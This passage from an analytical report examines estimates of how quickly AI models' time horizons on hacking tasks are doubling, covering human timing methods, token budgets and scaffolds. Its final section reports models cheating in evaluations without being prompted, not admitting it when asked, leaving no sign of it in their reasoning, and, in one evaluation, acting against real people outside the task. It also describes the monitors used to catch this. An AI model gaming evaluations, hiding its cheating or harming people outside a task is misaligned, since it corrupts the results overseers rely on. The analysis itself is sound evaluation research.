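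AISI's trend starts within that range. If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, some of the growth in the horizon between 2023 and 2025 took relatively little improvement in the models, and further growth at the same pace would be more impressive. But the finding comes from METR's tasks, most of which are not about hacking, and AISI's tasks may not have the same flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's horizons.

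### Where the human times come from

For the 2025 figure, AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long each task would take. By May 2026 it had timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. It had few human completion times for the six longest tasks, which it rated at eight to 12 hours. This gap affected the eight-month figure less than later ones, because in 2025 the horizons were still around an hour and the long tasks had less influence on them.

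METR measured task length more directly. For its original set of about 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and had to estimate the length of only 21 tasks. The people they timed were professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, who worked under the same conditions as the models and earned bonuses for finishing quickly. In the larger set that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 29% of the task lengths came from an expert rather than from timed attempts.

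The measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real faults to fix in METR's software, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fault took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results matched what METR would expect from the contractors' times. In hacking, someone who has recently exploited the same kind of flaw would presumably have a similar advantage over an equally experienced colleague who hasn't.

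A task's length also depends on how testers average people's times. METR uses the geometric mean, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the task's length is 60 minutes (the square root of 30 × 120), while the ordinary average would be 75. METR estimates that switching to ordinary averages would raise its task lengths by about 25%.

METR also ignores failed attempts. If five people try a task and all but the two fastest give up, the recorded times make the task look shorter than it is for a typical expert. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst for long tasks, which often fewer than half of the testers completed. The time people spend reading the instructions makes short tasks look longer than they are. Reading took up between a quarter and three quarters of the time on some tasks of five to 15 minutes, and had little to do with how hard they were.

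### What errors in the human times do

Random errors in task length have little effect on the trend, because overestimates on some tasks roughly cancel underestimates on others. Kwa and colleagues tested this by multiplying every task's length by a random factor, with a spread similar to that of the real human times, and the trend hardly changed.

Misjudging every task's length by the same factor changes the horizon but does not affect the doubling time. For example, if the experts estimated every task at twice its true length, a horizon that rose from 10 minutes to 60 would appear to rise from 20 minutes to 120. Both are sixfold increases, which over 28 months means a doubling time of 10.8 months.

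An error that grows with task length changes both the horizon and the doubling time. Suppose the experts estimate ten-minute tasks correctly but think one-hour tasks take two hours. The horizon then appears to rise from ten minutes to 120, a twelvefold increase, and the doubling time comes out at 7.8 months. The models are the same, but they seem to be improving much faster. If the experts had instead estimated half an hour for one-hour tasks, progress would have looked much slower than it was.

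Kwa and colleagues probably ran into this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software faults. Each fault comes with a rough estimate of how long an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code would need to fix it. METR treated fixes in the "less than 15 minutes" category as taking about four minutes, but four of them took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes in the one-to-four-hour category took contractors between two and three hours, about as expected.

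The estimated times for the easy tasks were therefore much too short. Weaker models solve mostly easy tasks, so their horizons were also too short, which made the later rise look steeper. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, while on METR's own tasks it was 143 days for models from 2024. Six tasks are a very small sample, so errors in the estimated human times may explain only part of that gap. AISI's 2025 figure also relied on estimates. If its experts underestimated the times for easy tasks in the same way, the true doubling time was longer than eight months.

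METR argues that such errors would not change its long-run doubling time much, even if they grew with task length, mainly because its longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as its shortest. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled nearly 12 times. If the estimates for the longest tasks were too high by a factor of two relative to those for the shortest, only one of those doublings would be spurious.

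This defence does not work nearly as well for AISI. At eight months each, there are only 3.5 doublings in 28 months. If the longer tasks were overestimated by a factor of two, there were only 2.5 doublings, and the doubling time was 11.2 months. Underestimating them by the same factor would mean there were 4.5 doublings, one every 6.2 months. An expert could easily be wrong by a factor of two about a task that nobody has timed. METR has a similar worry about its own recent results, because most of its longer tasks lack human times, and errors in their estimated lengths could distort its estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025.

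An independent study suggests how much the choice of human times can affect the horizon. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models. AISI's figure for about the same time was over an hour. For one set, the public Cybench collection, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each task in the original competition. These times are the fastest among many competitors, and often come from several people working together, so they can be far shorter than a typical expert's. They were also the main reference point for Peters's other estimates of competition tasks. In a later comment, Peters agreed that using first-solve times could be a significant reason why the study's horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

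If competition winners were always, say, five times as fast as a typical expert, Peters's horizons would be five times too short, but the doubling time would be unaffected. Peters found a doubling time of roughly five months, so the two studies differ on pace as well. It is hard to know why, because the tasks were different and Peters gave each model only one attempt per task. Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) lists the single attempt as a weakness, along with the study's heavy reliance on AI-assisted estimates of human times. AISI used experts' estimates and gave models several attempts at each task, so its figure seems better supported, though not by enough to dismiss five months.

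### Why AISI called eight months an upper bound

AISI's eight-month figure is an "upper bound" on the doubling time, meaning that the horizon was doubling at least once every eight months. It could have been doubling considerably faster, because AISI sometimes tested later versions of older models. Suppose the horizon appeared to double 3.5 times in 28 months, or once every eight months, but AISI had tested an updated version of the earliest model with twice the horizon of the original. The horizon would actually have doubled 4.5 times since the original's release, or once every 6.2 months. A low token limit could also hide some of the progress if newer models would have made better use of a higher one. Limits that shortened every model's horizon by the same factor would not affect the doubling time.

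AISI called the eight-month figure an estimate and published no confidence interval with it, so "upper bound" is too strong if readers take it as a guarantee. There are reasons to think progress was faster, but errors in the human times could still have made it look faster than it was. The other estimates from 2025 were both shorter, at about five months for Peters's hacking tasks and just under seven for METR's software tasks. They are only indirect evidence because they cover different tasks and, in METR's case, a much longer period, but they suggest that AISI's figure is more likely to understate the pace of progress than to overstate it.

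## Later estimates of the doubling time

AISI revised its eight-month figure within about two months of publishing it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It published this estimate only in May, together with results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were already far above the new trend.

### The 4.7-month estimate

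The new doubling time of 4.7 months is for the 80% time horizon, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9, in a year, compared with 2.8 at the old rate of eight months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under the same conditions. If it was on the trend line, the best models a year later would have a horizon of 94 minutes at the new rate, compared with 45 minutes at the old one.

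AISI had only a few models to fit the curve to, so it checked whether any one of them was responsible for the result. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual model.

This check can't detect errors that affect all the models, such as a mistake in the task lengths. The new trend covers only about 15 months, or 3.2 doublings, so it is as sensitive to such mistakes as the eight-month figure was. If the experts misjudged the longer tasks by a factor of two relative to the shorter ones, the true doubling time could be as short as 3.6 months or as long as 6.8. The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months is therefore much too narrow to be a confidence interval, and AISI does not present it as one.

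### Why the figure fell from eight months

AISI describes the 4.7-month doubling time as an acceleration from its November 2025 estimate. The two estimates cover different periods, so the change does not necessarily mean that progress sped up by two thirds over the winter. The Trends Report's curve starts in early 2023, while the new one starts in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

The change of starting date could explain the whole difference. Suppose the horizon doubled every 10.4 months from early 2023 until late 2024, and every 4.7 months after that. It would have doubled twice in the first 21 months and one and a half times in the next seven, or 3.5 times in the 28 months to mid-2025. That is an average of one doubling every eight months across the slow period and the fast one.

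METR's doubling time for software tasks also gets shorter when the starting date is later. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shortens it by about a third, with no change to the tasks or to any model's results. AISI's figure fell by 41%, and AISI moved its starting date by more than a year.

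Changes to the tasks can also affect the estimated doubling time. METR had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, which cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. AISI was also changing its suite and replacing some of its experts' time estimates with measured times.

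AISI's post doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed. It doesn't give the doubling time from early 2023 using the February results, or from late 2024 using the November results, either of which would help separate the effects. It also mentions the 2.5-million-token limit only in connection with the February estimate. The switch from 50% to 80% reliability doesn't explain the difference, because AISI's November estimate was eight months at both reliability levels.

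It is still likely that progress sped up around late 2024, since studies of other tasks also find faster growth among recent models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that time horizons on METR's tasks are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the change to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developers' software rewards success. Such training works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in capture-the-flag tasks. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

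Another possible explanation is the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks, between two and 30 minutes, though later results count against it. If Sonnet 4.5 was on AISI's trend line, the line runs from just under four minutes in November 2024 to about 33 minutes in February 2026, almost entirely within that stretch. Growth should then have slowed once horizons passed half an hour, but the next models improved faster than ever.

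### How two models outgrew the tasks

At the 4.7-month rate, a 16-minute horizon in September 2025 would have grown to about 45 minutes by April 2026. With a curve of typical steepness (a *k* of 1), a model with that horizon would complete eight-hour tasks about 27% of the time. But within the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or longer every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

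These results show that both models were well above the trend, but not by how much. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so any longer time horizon is an extrapolation. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

The formula for the curve shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's chance of success at 12 hours is 95%. Its 80% horizon is then

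12 hours × 4.75^(1/*k*)

which is 26 hours if *k* is 2, 57 hours if *k* is 1 and 271 hours if *k* is 0.5. The 95% is uncertain as well. A model that makes five attempts at each of six tasks and succeeds every time could easily have a 95% chance on each attempt, since it would get a perfect score 21% of the time. It could also have a 99% chance, in which case a *k* of 1 would put its 80% horizon at 297 hours.

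AISI's error bars are very wide at the top for this reason. Like METR, AISI calculated them by repeatedly sampling its tasks at random, in this case 1,000 times. The same task can appear more than once in a sample, which leaves others out. The only long task that GPT-5.5 sometimes failed would be missing from about 37% of the samples, so those samples would contain no failure on a long task to lower the curve.

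AISI says that without the token limit, models' success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon.

METR had the same problem with software. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March thought this prediction was much too conservative. Cotra advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they took people.

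When a suite has so few hard tasks left, the details of the analysis have more effect on the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but had less effect on older ones. A change of that size would be enough to affect a short trend like AISI's. If the horizon doubled 3.2 times in 15 months, lowering the last point by 20% would lengthen the doubling time from 4.7 months to 5.2.

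Adding longer tasks helps narrow the confidence intervals. When METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks. Timing people on such tasks is expensive because each attempt can take an expert more than a working day.

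AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. METR's results suggest a smaller jump in software. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 excluding Mythos Preview, and every 4.0 months including it. Mythos Preview may have improved more at hacking than at software in general, or METR's tasks may also have been too easy to show the full improvement.

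The estimated trend also depends on which version of a model is tested. The May results came from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which did better than the one AISI had tested in April. If AISI plots the newer checkpoint at the model's original release date, as it did with some older models in the Trends Report, the trend looks steeper than it was.

AISI does not appear to have published a newer doubling time. Its July comparison measured only how far freely downloadable models lagged behind the leading ones, which AISI put at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The December results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra come from a cyber range, so they can't extend the trend in task length, but they make it less likely that progress stalled after the spring. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, called them "a significant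 step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### Estimates from outside AISI

Peters's five-month estimate from July 2025 draws on data from a much longer period than either of AISI's. Peters tested models going back to GPT-2, from 2019, on tasks lasting from half a second to 25 hours. The shortest were command-line exercises that even the oldest models might be able to do. GPT-2 couldn't use tools, so Peters assigned it a score of zero on all the capture-the-flag tasks. The exponential curve fitted the results closely, with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit.

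Peters relied on the fastest competition teams' times, which helps explain the six-minute horizon and probably distorted the doubling time too. The command-line exercises had no winning teams, so only the time estimates for the longer tasks were too short. Correcting them would lengthen the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones, making the doubling time even shorter than five months. Peters later also cautioned that all the data on long tasks came from competition exercises, which cover only a small part of real offensive work.

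Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used METR's method in a 2026 study involving ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

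| Estimate for hacking tasks | Trend starts | Human times | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 2019 | Mostly AI-assisted estimates, based on the fastest teams | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 | Experts' estimates | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Late 2024 | Experts' estimates and some timed attempts | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
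| Lyptus, 2026 | 2019 | Study with ten professionals | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 2024 | Study with ten professionals | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The two estimates that start in 2019 differ widely. A doubling time of five months means more than twice as much growth per year as one of 9.8 months, and correcting Peters's task lengths would probably widen the gap. Lyptus's figure deserves more weight because security professionals took part in its study, whereas Peters is a software engineer.

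The estimates for recent models are closer together. Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months is longer than AISI's 4.7, but Lyptus's trend starts earlier in 2024, before reasoning models were released. The newest models Lyptus tested were also improving faster than the average. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter by Jack Clark, reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were above both of Lyptus's trend lines. Those models came out two months before Mythos Preview, so the two record-breaking models AISI tested were not the first to beat a trend in hacking.

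The estimates for software are even shorter. METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days, or just under three months, while AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's data. The two calculations use different starting dates, models and success rates (50% for METR and 80% for AISI).

METR's newest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The LessWrong post gave the same growth rate, so there was little sign by November 2026 of the slowdown it had predicted.

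The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A program can check every capture-the-flag answer, so AISI's suite measures the kind of work at which models are improving fastest.

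### Agreement on pace, disagreement on level

For models released since 2024, these estimates all fall between about three and six months. This supports AISI's conclusion that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled "on the order of months, not years". But differences within this range have a large effect over time. Over two years, that length grows about 19-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months, and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

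The studies agree much less about how long a task models can complete at a given date. The best model Peters tested, o4-mini, was released in April 2025 and had a six-minute horizon. At the growth rate Peters found, the best models would have reached 24 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus found horizons of about three hours for models released that month. METR found a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for one of those models, Opus 4.6.

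AISI's and Lyptus's estimates may be closer than they look. AISI's trend line reaches an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes in February 2026, again assuming that Sonnet 4.5 was on it. If *k* is 1, the 50% horizon is four times as long, or about two hours and 12 minutes. AISI and Lyptus also used similar token limits. When Lyptus retried GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with ten million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress.

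A reanalysis of METR's data confirms that the doubling time is much easier to measure than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

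ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If AISI assigned its hacking tasks that way, the recorded times for the long tasks are shorter than a typical expert would need, and the true doubling time is shorter than 4.7 months.

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that even the pace of improvement carries over from tests to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI with the METR horizons implied by the same models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or two years of progress at AISI's 4.7-month rate. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026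 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. That comparison covers only four months, and the data concern research at AI companies rather than hacking, but they are a reason not to apply AISI's doubling time to work outside its test suite.

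## How computing budget, scaffolds and cheating change the scores

A model's score on AISI's hacking tasks depends partly on how AISI runs the test. A model may fail a task it could have solved with more tokens or a better scaffold, which makes its score too low. It may also get the flag by breaking the task's rules, which makes its score too high unless the testers notice. AISI has published evidence on token budgets, scaffolds and cheating.

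### Improving the scaffold

In the Trends Report's two-week scaffold experiment, AISI staff added known attack patterns to the model's standing instructions, improved the tool that runs its commands, and restructured the scaffold for longer tasks. The score rose by nearly ten percentage points with the same model and the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The new scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as the old one to reach a 25% success rate. At that level, switching scaffolds helped almost as much as increasing the token budget eightfold.

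It is less clear how far the gain would carry over to other tasks. The Trends Report's text describes a gain on AISI's "development set", the tasks staff use to try out improvements, but the chart's caption suggests that staff tuned the scaffold on one set of tasks and measured the gain on another. If they used the same tasks for both, part of the gain may come from the scaffold happening to suit those tasks.

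The benefit of a better scaffold has changed over time, so readers can't add ten points to every other score. On the SWE-bench software tasks, the best outside scaffolds had their largest advantage over a basic one in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The advantage then shrank. AISI could not tell whether newer models need less help, whether the test was running out of hard tasks, or whether scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

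### Raising the token budget

McFadyen and colleagues count both the tokens a model reads and those it writes toward its budget. An agent normally rereads the record of its work at every step, so the budget runs out faster than its size suggests. With a record of 100,000 tokens, a budget of 2.5 million allows about 25 more steps, and a budget of 50 million allows about 500.

Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely made much difference, because models tended to lose track of long attempts or fail to recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that this had changed. Each had tested models released up to November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. AISI's scaffold condensed the record of each attempt as it grew, so the model could keep track of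 a longer history. AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as testers typically allow, while older models also gained, but less.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model goes from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times, and each doubling adds 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

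Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when they could use between 10 and 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks. AISI warns that it made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and that it cannot fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But old and new models used the same type of scaffold, so the difference in their results probably comes from the models.

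Larger token budgets help with hacking because a model can try an attack, see what happens and try again. McFadyen and colleagues found that on HealthBench, a set of medical questions that offers no such feedback, models scored hardly better with 10 million tokens than with 16,000. On the narrow cyber suite, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, by the low standard of at least one percentage point for a tenfold increase in budget. Even so, AISI's high-budget scores are probably somewhat below what the models could reach.

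*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving over the whole range, but beyond a certain point each doubling of the budget added less than the one before.

### What the extra tokens cost

Attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost under $1 on easy tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few. At $10 an attempt, giving a model five attempts at all 96 tasks in the narrow cyber suite would cost about $4,800. A government body can easily afford that, and almost any criminal could afford a single attempt.

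Irregular proposes judging budgets by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if three of ten $10 attempts succeed, the cost per success is about $33. This figure is very high when the budget is so small that almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

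An attacker could also divide the same number of tokens among many short attempts. In AISI's example, 25 attempts with 2 million tokens each use as much as one attempt with 50 million. If each short attempt had a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long attempt. But models tend to be consistent on a given task, so a 5% average mostly means that the model can do one task in 20 within 2 million tokens. Repeating short attempts at the other 19 achieves little, and a longer attempt has a better chance.

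Token prices vary widely between models. In July 2026 AISI used developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another freely downloadable model. V4-Pro was the weakest of the three, but on narrow tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

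A fixed token budget can therefore cost very different amounts, and an attacker is more likely to be short of money than of tokens. The strongest models aren't necessarily expensive to use. In AISI's December tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest solution of the hardest cyber range used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

### Why the doubling time depends on the budget

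In mid-2026 AISI compared the length of 78 hacking tasks with the fewest tokens that any of 11 models had used to solve each one. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed = *c* × *t*^*b*

Here *t* is the time a human expert would need, *c* is a constant, and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If *b* is 1, a task that takes an expert twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If *b* is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI found the same pattern in METR's software tasks. The comparison uses the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasted effort alone can't explain why longer tasks need more tokens.

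AISI adds that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. These figures can only be a rough guide. If token use scales with task length raised to a power of at most 1, a one-hour task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, far below the roughly thousandfold increase in AISI's figures.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Suppose a model needs a million tokens for a one-hour task, and the number it needs rises in proportion to task length. With a budget of 2.5 million, it would run out on any task longer than two and a half hours, however skilled it was. But individual models can differ greatly from this pattern. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, although no model had completed a 20-hour simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million.

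AISI then estimated time horizons at different token budgets. It didn't need to run a separate test for each budget, because an attempt that succeeds after eight million tokens would have failed under any smaller limit. The table shows the results, with doubling times that The Decoder took from AISI's chart.

| Measure | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
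| 80% horizon of the best models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| Doubling time for models from the past year | 67–91 days | 40–50 days |

The 14-hour figure is rough because it is longer than any task in the suite. It also depends partly on how strongly AISI regularised the curve fit.

The rise from 40 minutes to four hours is better supported, since both figures are within the range of AISI's tasks. Twenty times as many tokens produced this sixfold increase. If running out of tokens were the only thing that stopped this model, the power law would imply an increase of at least 20-fold. The low budget therefore accounts for much of the model's difficulty with long tasks, but not all of it.

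AISI describes the past year's trend as about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. As an invented example, suppose an older model has a horizon of 15 minutes at the lower budget and 30 minutes at the higher one, while a model released a year later has horizons of two hours and 16 hours. The horizon then doubles three times in the year at the lower budget, or once every four months, and five times at the higher budget, or once every 2.4 months.

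McFadyen and colleagues examined why newer models perform better. On the narrow cyber suite, newer models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens when they succeeded. The first two gains were largest on the harder tasks.

The doubling time therefore depends partly on the test, and a figure quoted without its token budget is incomplete. It also depends on the period measured. Even with the small budget, the doubling times in the table are much shorter than the earlier estimate of 4.7 months, because they cover only the most recent models. Making the 4.7-month figure 60% faster would mix up two different trends.

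AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its main trend. It accepts that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, but keeps them so that it can still measure horizons and compare models over time. That is reasonable, because a trend would mean little if AISI gave each new model a larger budget than the last. But the limit holds back newer models more than older ones, so the trend probably understates how fast the best achievable performance is rising.

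McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of token budgets, and AISI says it now tests leading models at several budgets. AISI discloses its token limits, whereas 42 of the 61 published sources on other AI tests that McFadyen and colleagues examined gave no token budget.

Lyptus Research's retest of GPT-5.3 Codex, which agentlab-fun describes, provides some independent evidence that a larger budget improves results. But Lyptus retried only the tasks the model had failed, which gave it another chance to succeed by luck, so some of the increase in its horizon may not be due to the larger budget.

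### When models break the rules

In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it had checked for cheating sometimes attempted it in hacking tests, without being prompted to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action outside a task's scope, or one that its rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

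Cheating can make a score misleading because the marking program checks only the flag, not how the model got it. If the model used a shortcut that exists only in the test, its success isn't evidence that it could exploit the weakness the task was meant to test.

Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Opus 4.7 was at 9.1%, GPT-5.5 at 11.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often. AISI thinks the details of a model's training have a large influence on how often it cheats.

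These figures come from a monitor, a language model that checks the record of each attempt for rule-breaking. AISI calls them lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. AISI also worked to reduce false alarms, but any that remain would make the rates too high.

The rates include failed attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how much cheating raised the scores. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts. Even if all 67 had wrongly counted as successes, its average would have been about 14 points too high. The real error should be much smaller, because some of the cheating failed and AISI's staff look for the rest. But the error at a single difficulty level could be larger than the average error if most of the cheating happened there.

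AISI says its staff review transcripts, the step-by-step records of attempts, for every capability evaluation it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has gone uncaught in its published results. This is useful assurance, but the staff and the monitor could both have missed some cheating. AISI doesn't say how many transcripts its staff read in full, and five attempts at each of 95 tasks would produce 475 transcripts per model.

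CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, warns that reading transcripts by hand can take too long and that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. It recommends using AI tools to help find it. AISI's combination of a monitor and human readers follows that advice.

The models did not consistently admit to cheating when AISI asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they write while working is also an unreliable way to detect cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

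AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened its security after agents in one evaluation acted against real people outside the task, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now restricts internet access more tightly and monitors attempts as they happen, and it has reconsidered how it designs its evaluations. These changes should make cheating harder to do and easier to catch. But AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so the restrictions may also lower some scores earned without cheating. Results from before and after the changes may not be strictly comparable.

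### How much cheating can distort a result

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same type of scaffold. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
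| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

Each of the three ways of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with skills it didn't demonstrate. Leaving out the affected attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones.

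Results from public hacking tasks also show that marking all cheating as failure can overcorrect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench. When they gave no instructions about cheating, 37.1% of the models' successes involved it. Counting those successes as failures lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

When the researchers strictly forbade cheating, the clean success rate rose to about 34%. Roughly half of the 15-point gap therefore seems to have come from tasks the models could solve without cheating. Cybench is public, and the baseline test did little to discourage cheating, so the 37.1% can't be used as an estimate for AISI's private suite.

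Cheating was probably less of a problem in 2025. CAISI searched its own Cybench results for one common kind of cheating and found it in only four successes, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It found none among the other models it checked, including Claude Opus 4. These models are from the period the Trends Report covers, so cheating probably had little effect on AISI's 50% score for apprentice tasks, although CAISI did not search for every kind of cheating.

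### Which effect is larger

AISI's evidence suggests that its published results understate what models can do, even allowing for undetected cheating. The best guide to how much the 50% score understates is the scaffold experiment, in which the score rose by nearly ten points. A larger token budget would probably have raised it too, though by less than for the models of 2026. The highest achievable score on apprentice tasks in late 2025 was therefore probably above 50%, and perhaps 60% or more.

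The understatement is much larger for time horizons in 2026. Raising the token budget lengthened the best models' estimated horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours, even without a scaffold built for each model. AISI measured this effect directly, but its conclusion that cheating has not inflated the scores depends on its staff having found every case that mattered.

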